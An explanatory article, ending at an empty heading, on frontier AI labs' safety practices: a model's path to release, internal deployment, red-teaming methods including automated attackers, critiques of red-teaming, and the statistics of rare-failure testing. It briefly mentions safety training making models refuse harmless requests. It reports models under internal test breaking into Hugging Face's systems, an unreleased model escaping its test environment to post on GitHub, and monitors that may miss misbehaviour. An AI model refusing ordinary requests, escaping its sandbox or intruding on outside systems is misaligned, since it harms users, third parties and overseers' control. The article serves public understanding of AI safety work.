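# Safety practices at frontier AI labs since 2018: red-teaming, model cards and safety teams compared with safety norms in earlier technologies

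## How a model gets from training to release, and where safety work enters

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The main Western examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Their models write software, answer medical questions and operate computers on a user's behalf. These abilities can also be used to cause harm, as when a thief uses a model to find a flaw in someone else's program. Since 2018 the labs have adopted, to varying degrees, three practices to limit such harm: red-teaming, model cards and safety teams.

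Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or product behave harmfully so that staff can find and reduce the faults. The term comes from computer security, where a red team imitates an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the labs founded, uses the term broadly in *What is Red Teaming?* to mean any structured search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to the infrastructure around a model. A model card is a document that a lab publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and limits. Some labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now publish a longer version called a system card, which also covers the model's safeguards and safety tests. A safety team's main job is to study, test for or reduce harm from the lab's own models.

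A lab can red-team a model, publish a model card and employ a large safety team, and still release a dangerous model. None of these practices is a licence, and their effect depends largely on when they enter a model's development and how much power they have at that stage.

### One model's path: GPT-6 Astra

Labs differ in how they bring a model to release, and each changes its procedure from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because the company documented the process unusually fully, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and several notices from the weeks before release. Nearly all of this material is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders have tested only parts of it.

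A model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text and other data. OpenAI filters this data, partly to reduce the amount of personal information in it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure reinforces whatever scored well. OpenAI uses this stage to teach a model to reason before it answers. The model writes out its reasoning in a text called the chain of thought, which staff and monitoring software can read.

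Further training shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI trains the model on many examples of how its Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models' conduct, applies to particular situations, and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Red-teaming begins at this stage, well before launch. An automated attacker, GPT-Red, produces hostile prompts, and OpenAI trains the model to withstand them. In some tests, the company takes half the prompts from an attacker it did not use in training, to check that the model has learned more than how to resist GPT-Red's particular attacks.

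The next step is internal deployment, the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems. For Astra, OpenAI introduced tests of whether the model keeps to its instructions and permissions, and the results could block internal use. After a further period of restricted use, Astra became widely available to staff as a coding agent. Automated monitors check the model's activity as it works. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

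Meanwhile the lab runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous. OpenAI compares the results with the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. One biology test, for example, has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the warning line at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.78%. It exceeded the warning line on three of four such tests, though on one of them only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology as a precaution.

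Cybersecurity mattered more to this launch. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal tests could not rule out the top level of cyber capability, "Critical". A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

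Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own specialists saw Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so the Critical rating relies heavily on in-house evidence. That evidence still deserves some trust, since OpenAI had to add safeguards and delay parts of its own product because of it.

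A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as trained refusals, misuse filters or restricted access. OpenAI combines several. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, a slower model reads those and blocks dangerous answers, and the company can restrict or ban users who keep trying to get them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for adding layers of safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. Red-teamers then attack the combined safeguards. Four private firms did so for Astra, and none found a jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's refusals) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which the company says it addressed.

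OpenAI then compiled an internal report on the safeguards for sign-off. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, considered the report and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, after training was over and leadership had made its decision. A card published at that point informs the public about a launch more than it restrains one. Cards can also be revised after publication, and OpenAI amended Astra's three times in September, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. OpenAI released the model in stages, giving the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and later to vetted defenders.

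Monitoring continues after launch. For most uses of Astra that involve tools, software reviews the model's chain of thought and actions, and can pause a conversation when it detects serious misbehaviour. The software runs while the model works and doesn't approve each step in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that the software may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after the harm has occurred.

### Why internal deployment matters

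The danger from a frontier model begins before its release, because the company first uses it internally for weeks or months, often with fewer restrictions than it applies to customers.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that the public can also use. A model that writes training code or generates training data for its successor is in a sensitive position whether or not it is also on sale. The term here therefore covers all use by the lab's own staff and systems, though the period before release raises the hardest problems.

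*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives several reasons for concern about internal use. Internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training systems, security controls and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Staff may use versions without the usual refusals. The newest internal model is generally more capable than anything on the market, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The model could cause harm by acting on its own, or an employee could misuse it. Sabotage of AI research could also affect later models before anyone noticed.

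Such harm has already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of them was a research prototype it had never intended to release, so no launch review would have examined it. OpenAI had lowered the models' refusals for the test. It later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, but those safeguards were off during the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know of the intrusion until a week after it occurred. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and restarted a large training run only on 28 August.

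This was not the only such incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that a day earlier OpenAI had described pausing a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In August Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its setup, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu.

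The internal period varies in length. Delaney and colleagues put it at about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which went to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026. Some models may never be released. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. Twenty opinions are weak evidence about the future, but labs have a clear incentive to keep such models internal, because selling one would also give rivals a faster way to catch up.

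*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about public releases. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information developers should disclose about it.

### Adoption from 2018 to 2026

The practices spread first by imitation and voluntary promise, and law followed later.

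- **October 2018:** Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose the model card.
- **August 2022:** OpenAI begins recruiting outside experts, eventually 41, to red-team GPT-4, in one of the first large external exercises at a frontier lab.
- **July 2023:** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
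- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul; four more join later.
- **August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **January 2026:** California's SB 53 takes effect.
- **December 2026:** New York's RAISE Act is weeks from taking effect, on 1 January 2027.

In the voluntary commitments made at the White House, the companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release and to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The voluntary Seoul commitments covered more of the process. Signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training where appropriate, and to publish safety frameworks. Neither set of commitments gave anyone the power to punish a company that fell short.

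Companies only partly followed through on the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. None of the twelve was Chinese, although Zhipu AI had signed at Seoul. A company without a published framework may still do safety work, but outsiders have no document to hold it to.

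### Four questions for any safety practice

Other industries have long had to control products that can do harm while still in development. Stix and colleagues reviewed how regulators treat dangerous pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides, reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They repeatedly found risk evaluation under some form of oversight, disclosure of safety-critical information, and limits on who inside the organisation may handle the product. An AI lab can be compared with these industries using four questions that engineers ask of any safety practice.

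A regulator may have to show that a product is dangerous before removing it, or the maker may have to show that it is safe before selling it. The second arrangement is far more demanding, because a lack of evidence about safety then blocks the sale. With Astra, OpenAI took on the burden of showing that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, under a standard it had written itself.

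Testers from outside the company have less reason to be lenient, but their independence is of little use without access and time. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined how readable Astra's reasoning was. Limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis, and the institute could not complete the part on the model acting as an agent.

METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Someone must have the authority to invoke these conditions, and it matters whether that person is also responsible for revenue.

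An industry can learn from an accident only if investigators can establish what happened and competitors can read the findings. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, extended its monitoring and promised a technical report. It also arranged the outside investigation itself, bringing in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings and the terms of their engagement.

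## How people red-team a model

Red-teaming has a longer history outside AI than the other two practices. In the 1960s, the US military used the name "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union in its simulations and "blue team" for the side that played the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Planners wanted someone to look at their plans as an enemy would.

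Computer security adopted the term "red team" for attackers whom an organisation hires to break into its own systems. The closest commercial service is the penetration test, which follows a settled routine. The client and the testers agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, how and when. The testers look for ways in and rate each flaw by severity, often on a standard ten-point scale. The client repairs the flaws, usually the worst first, and the testers check the repairs. If a flaw lies in a product that other people also use, the finder normally follows a practice called coordinated disclosure, warning the maker in private and publishing only after a set period, commonly 90 days.

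The term "red-teaming" became looser when people applied it to AI. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, observes that many people take an AI red team to be a group that tries to make a model produce unwanted outputs, but others use the word for almost any test of what a model can do. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces public exercises partly to hacking and content moderation. The term is looser in AI because someone must decide whether a model's answer was harmful before they can say an attack succeeded, whereas it is clear whether a hired burglar got into a building.

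### The steps of an exercise

A lab begins by choosing which harms to look for. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, advise pairing each area with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. OpenAI's staff draft the list because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then widen or sharpen it. Testers will probably report no problems in an area, such as medical advice, that nobody asked them to examine.

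Labs recruit testers to suit the harms they are testing for. The 41 outside experts who tested GPT-4 came from fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A chemist, unlike most people, can tell whether a dangerous-sounding answer would work. Crowdsourcing provides more testers, but Feffer and colleagues found that under a time limit they tend to return to whichever topic yields a harmful answer fastest. Some experts, however, have research or business interests that benefit from early access to a model. Provoking violent or hateful material all day can also distress testers, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

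Testers learn different things from different versions of the model. An early version without safeguards shows the lab how dangerous the underlying model is, but it is awkward to use and the findings may be out of date by launch. A nearly finished version lets testers see what gets past the safeguards. After launch, they can test the whole system, including monitoring and account bans, but by then the public is using it too.

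Microsoft tested at two of these stages when it built Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4. It asked more than 20 of its specialists to find as many kinds of failure as possible in the raw model. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat in weekly rounds, with safeguards in place. They started with a list of risks from the raw-model tests and found new ones.

Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, spends most of its effort on products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the team has carried out 80 operations since 2021, covering 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of these, models 24%, and plugins and copilots the rest. One lesson the team drew was to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. For example, an invented fact does far more damage in a patient's notes than in a short story.

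Labs give testers open-ended instructions when looking for unfamiliar risks, but specify the adversary and format when checking a particular safeguard. The interface also affects how people test, since testers with a chat window behave more like ordinary users, while those with programmatic access can run many attempts. Testers record the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, and a severity rating with their reasons for it, because the lab will need these details to repeat the test.

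Someone then has to judge the model's answers. Some clearly break the lab's usage policies, but others fall under no existing rule, and the lab has to decide whether to write one. Testers of GPT-4o's speech functions found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to build a safeguard against this and a test that detects when the model departs from the approved voice.

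Labs get the most lasting value from red-teaming by turning the findings into automated tests. In DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations of their prompts, and had a second GPT-4 program check whether the system refused the bad requests or reworded them safely. Such a test is easy to repeat on the next model. OpenAI still works this way. Part of the evidence in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra comes from requests that human red-teamers first wrote.

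The last step is to attack the model again. For Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds and also ran its newest automated attackers. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote the test, which measured only the model's own refusals and left out the other layers of safeguards. New attacks are more informative than repeated ones, because a lab can train a model to resist known jailbreaks without making it much safer against future ones.

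### Crowds and experts, 2022 to 2026

In an early exercise at Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers talked with the company's models and tried to make them behave badly. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. They did not know which model they faced. The models came in three sizes, each with four versions, one without a safety measure and three with different measures. After each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave Anthropic data to train a program that scores harm. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4.

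The crowd made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. That rate is uncertain because three reviewers who reread a sample of 1,000 conversations often disagreed with the attackers and with one another. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

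The crowdworkers' coverage was uneven too. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers repeatedly filled in the same template to earn more per hour. The most common targets were discrimination, hate speech and violence. Attempts to draw out non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code.

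Even so, the crowd exposed a weakness that fixed test questions had missed. On those questions, Anthropic had made a model markedly less toxic by showing it 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Against people who adapted their approach, models shown these conversations did no better than models that weren't. Training on human preferences did help, and it helped more in larger models.

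In August 2023 the organisers of a public exercise at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, invited attendees to attack several companies' models. CSET (2024) describes it as a high-profile partnership with the White House, built around prompt challenges that almost anyone could try. Each participant had one timed task of under an hour, and Feffer and colleagues warn that such limits may leave harms that are harder to provoke untested. The event probably did more to teach the public about the models than to measure them. The 2024 event was more procedural and imitated a realistic evaluation.

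Experts can examine a single danger in more depth. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity specialists. It gave them an interface without the monitoring used on its public products and taught them how to get past the model's refusals, so that they could judge what information the model could provide. The model seldom produced detailed, accurate information at an expert's level in most areas, but it did so more often in some. Anthropic concluded that, without safeguards, such models might speed up attempts to misuse biology within two or three years.

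By 2025 the outside effort had grown severalfold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which CyberScoop quotes, reports more than 9,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 external testers and experts, or roughly 22 hours each. The testers gave priority to four risks: violent attack planning, reliable jailbreaks, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which a web page or document that the model reads contains hostile instructions. SC Media reported a lower figure of about 5,000 hours from an OpenAI spokesperson, so the two counts may cover different work. Microsoft's red team judged GPT-5's safety profile among the strongest of any OpenAI model, though Microsoft was also building the model into its own products. At least three groups of outside researchers nevertheless said they had jailbroken it. The hours of testing do not measure how hard the model is to break.

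More recent exercises concentrate on a few severe harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company commissioned targeted red-teaming of the model's cybersecurity and biology capabilities, and separately collected feedback from nearly 200 partners with early access. One team's failure to break a model is weak evidence that another team would fail. For example, OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks in Astra, although four outside firms had found no severe ones.

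### When a model writes the attacks

Human attackers are slow and expensive, and their results depend on their imagination. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed automating the work. One model wrote questions that seemed likely to provoke a bad answer, and the target, a chatbot version of DeepMind's Gopher model, answered them. A third program scored the answers and picked out the failures, which included offensive remarks, leaked training data and bias against particular groups.

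The machine-written questions were at least as good at provoking offensive answers as questions people wrote for earlier studies. The Frontier Model Forum says about 500,000 of the questions succeeded, but the abstract of Perez and colleagues' paper reports tens of thousands of offensive replies, so 500,000 is probably the total number of questions the model wrote. Either number is more than 41 experts could write by hand.

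OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company used in training GPT-5.6, goes much further because it learns from its failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacking model against a varied group of defending models. Both sides train at the same time, so each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender reveal simulated private data, and control over one limited part of what the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real adversary could not carry out. The attacker earns a reward if the defender fails, and the defender earns one by resisting the attack and still finishing its original task.

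Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of reinforcement learning after initial training. GPT-Red successfully attacked every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5. It also succeeded more often than human red-teamers had in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, which differed from those it had trained on. By July 2026 OpenAI had used GPT-Red or its forerunners in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

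Automated red-teaming can run more attacks than people can, and faster, and by 2026 it had also become skilled. GPT-Red found new strategies and used them against models it had not attacked before, which weakens the usual criticism that automation lacks novelty. The criticism is that a program that has learned from old attacks will produce similar ones, and that a model trained against them may learn to resist only those patterns.

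But Wallace and colleagues chose the kinds of harm in advance, and automatic scoring requires a definition of failure. The testers of GPT-4o noticed the model imitating the user's voice without having been told to look for it, and recognised it as a problem. Only then could OpenAI write a test for it. Microsoft's red team similarly came to use automation to test more widely and people for judgement. The choice of tool can also mislead testers. A CSET researcher who reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and related tools warned that a tool built to imitate a malicious outsider may reveal little about the damage a model could do on its own while serving an honest user.

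### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that red-teaming verges on security theatre when companies and governments offer it as an answer to every worry about AI. Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The researchers examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it, which version of a model to test or what to report. Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language. Far fewer looked at harms that nearly everyone would object to, such as leaks of private data.

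The critics object most sharply to what happens after testing. Testers found harmful behaviour in all six cases, but no developer decided against release as a result. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked. Internal teams may hesitate to recommend blocking a launch, and external teams that would recommend it usually cannot enforce it. Under these conditions, the critics say, red-teaming can become little more than a stamp of approval.

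The finding about releases is weaker evidence than it looks. Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for public reports, and companies mostly publicise tests of models that they go on to launch. If testing had stopped a model's release, the case would probably never have entered the sample. The researchers acknowledge that companies may do more in private, and they credit red-teaming with exposing, in every case, faults that more systematic methods had missed. They object mainly to using the word "red-teaming" as a guarantee.

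The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had conceded part of this in October 2023, before Feffer and colleagues wrote. It admitted that people lacked a clear definition of AI red-teaming and offered its own, but that definition is broad enough to cover nearly any search for harm, so it doesn't settle much. The Forum's description of red-teaming as a cycle, in which a team fixes what it finds and then tests again, is more helpful because the second test can show that a fix failed. In the same document, Anthropic called the practice "presently more art than science". In a later brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Forum tried to sort tests by function and conceded that their methods, purposes and terminology still differed substantially.

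CSET offers a different defence, based on a December 2024 workshop of academics, officials and company staff. It argues that some confusion is natural in a young field, and that the worst mistake is misinterpreting the results. Red-teamers can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none. In CSET's words, "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it." On that view, when a company announces that it has red-teamed a model, the public learns only that the company looked for weaknesses.

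CSET also proposes ways to make red-teaming more rigorous. Testers could attack a model with and without its safeguards to learn how much the safeguards contribute. They could measure how much an attacker has to change a prompt to make it work on each new version. They could also test whole systems, since some failures appear only when a model exchanges data with other software. These proposals would address much of the criticism, but a lab can skip all of them and still truthfully say that it has red-teamed its model.

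### Compared with a penetration test

A penetration tester's contract defines what the tester may attack, so the client knows what the tester did not examine. Labs also set a scope, and OpenAI's instructions to outside testers can be quite specific, but the public seldom sees that scope. Feffer and colleagues ask developers to name the significant risks that they knowingly left untested, which would take little effort and reveal few secrets. Scope is also harder to define for a model than for a computer network, because users can ask a model about anything.

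AI labs also have less settled methods for rating severity than security testers, who share a common scale. OpenAI judged Astra's jailbreaks against its own criteria, and the reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise could not reliably agree on whether an attack had worked.

Neither AI red-teaming nor computer security testing carries a general duty to fix what testers find. In computer security, contracts and industry rules impose that duty. The payment card industry's standard, for example, requires the companies it covers to correct exploitable flaws and repeat the test. At frontier AI labs, the corresponding obligations come mostly from policies the labs wrote themselves. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, accept that this is insufficient and say that red-teaming should be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

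An engineer can often remove a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a model usually makes a bad answer less likely without making it impossible. Retraining can also make a model too cautious. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety training led models to refuse harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke. A lab that retests a model after retraining therefore has to check for new refusals as well as old failures.

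AI labs compare most favorably with earlier fields in how they retest after a fix. Microsoft's weekly rounds of testing and OpenAI's repeated jailbreak attempts resemble a penetration tester's return visit to check that a flaw has been fixed. Because automated attacks are cheap, a lab can repeat the check more often than most security firms could. The main difference is that the lab generally decides for itself whether the fix worked.

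Clients usually keep penetration test reports confidential, so a system card may tell the public more about a model's tests than a bank would reveal about its own. But computer security also has a custom of coordinated disclosure, which puts pressure on a maker to act before a deadline. Feffer and colleagues found one clear parallel in AI, in which researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI changed the product only after the paper appeared. In most of the other cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the weaknesses that researchers reported persisted.

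Red-teamers also have strong reasons to keep their findings private, since a detailed report could teach an attacker. Anthropic did release all 38,961 attacks from its 2022 exercise, after removing personal details, but those attacks involved models far less capable than today's. Developers could still publish the scope, hours, costs, success rates and fixes without publishing any working attacks, but they do so unevenly. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, which Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented at DEF CON in 2026, argues that reporting is still inconsistent enough to make results harder to interpret and trust.

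## What a test result can prove about a model

Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, because the next attacker may try something different or be luckier. CSET calls the results a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

The value of a clean result also depends on the kind of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a behavioural test measures what it will do, such as whether it helps a stranger who wants to break into a computer. One genuine success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. A behavioural test needs to measure how often a model misbehaves, because almost any model will do so occasionally.

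A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even though it still has the knowledge. OpenAI allowed for this on one of Astra's biology tests by counting refusals as correct answers.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of request with probability p, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of a safe answer is then 1 − p, and the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n.

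A tester who has seen n safe answers and no harmful ones wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read of an operation with no recorded complications, or who have not yet had a serious complication themselves.

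If a model passes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures, though the true number might be zero.

Drug companies face the same problem when a side effect doesn't appear in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect them to use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, and they can apply it separately to groups such as older patients. With a small sample, the limit can be much higher than the real risk. AI testers should look at subgroups too. If only 100 of the 10,000 clean trials were in Swahili, the upper limit for Swahili speakers is 3%, a hundred times higher than for the whole test.

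### What happens when people try again

Someone who wants to misuse a model can make many attempts. If each has probability p of working, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a person has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 63% in 100 and more than 99% in 500. Even the model that had no failures in 10,000 trials could be vulnerable. If its true failure rate were at the ceiling of 3 in 10,000, a person who made 1,000 attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

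These figures are correct only if every attempt is independent and has the same chance of working, which is seldom true. Astra, for example, refused 91.5% of one set of requests for help with cyberattacks. If each request had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would work 59% of the time. But perhaps 8.5% of the requests always work and the others never do. Repeating a failed request would then achieve nothing, and a working request would succeed on the first try. To distinguish these cases, a lab has to run each request many times and publish more than the average.

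Attackers also learn from their failures, as GPT-Red does, so the hundredth attempt is likely to be better than the first. Account bans counter this by limiting the number of attempts.

Test prompts may not be independent either. If a program produces 10,000 prompts by rewording 50 originals, the lab has run closer to 50 trials than 10,000, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to as much as 6%. The prompts must also resemble real use if the lab wants to predict how often the public will see a failure. Red-teamers deliberately choose unrepresentative prompts, which helps them find faults but makes their success rate a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will see them.

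### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators have long set numerical targets for rare failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to makers of large aircraft, ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its consequences. The last column below applies the rule of three to the FAA's figures.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing alone |
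|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

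The target of one in a billion came from rough arithmetic that the British aviation authority did when it certified Concorde. It put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. It then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, and the FAA says that it is not a goal for the overall accident rate.

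The target is less strict than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years with a system that just meets the target, there is about a 10% chance that the system will fail catastrophically at least once. A popular AI model may handle far more requests than the number of hours such a fleet would fly.

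### Why testing alone cannot reach it

Two papers published in 1993 showed that testing alone could not demonstrate very high reliability in software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. Even with 10,000 copies running, the expected wait would be 114 years.

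Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Removing the last bug needed to reach the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Common bugs show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

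Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To justify even odds of a billion hours without failure, the program would first have to run for a billion hours without failing.

AI labs can partly overcome this problem because they can send a chatbot millions of separate prompts in parallel, whereas a flight computer has to be tested more or less in real time. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes practical for a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends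 on the system and the evidence available.

But they warned that as tests get longer, doubts about the tests themselves matter more, including doubts about the program that judges the answers. The disagreements among Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 and the error in Astra's health scores showed that this is a serious problem for AI. If an automatic grader misses half of all harmful answers at random, the rule-of-three ceiling doubles. If it always misses one type of harmful answer, adding prompts will not reveal the problem.

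### What aviation relies on instead

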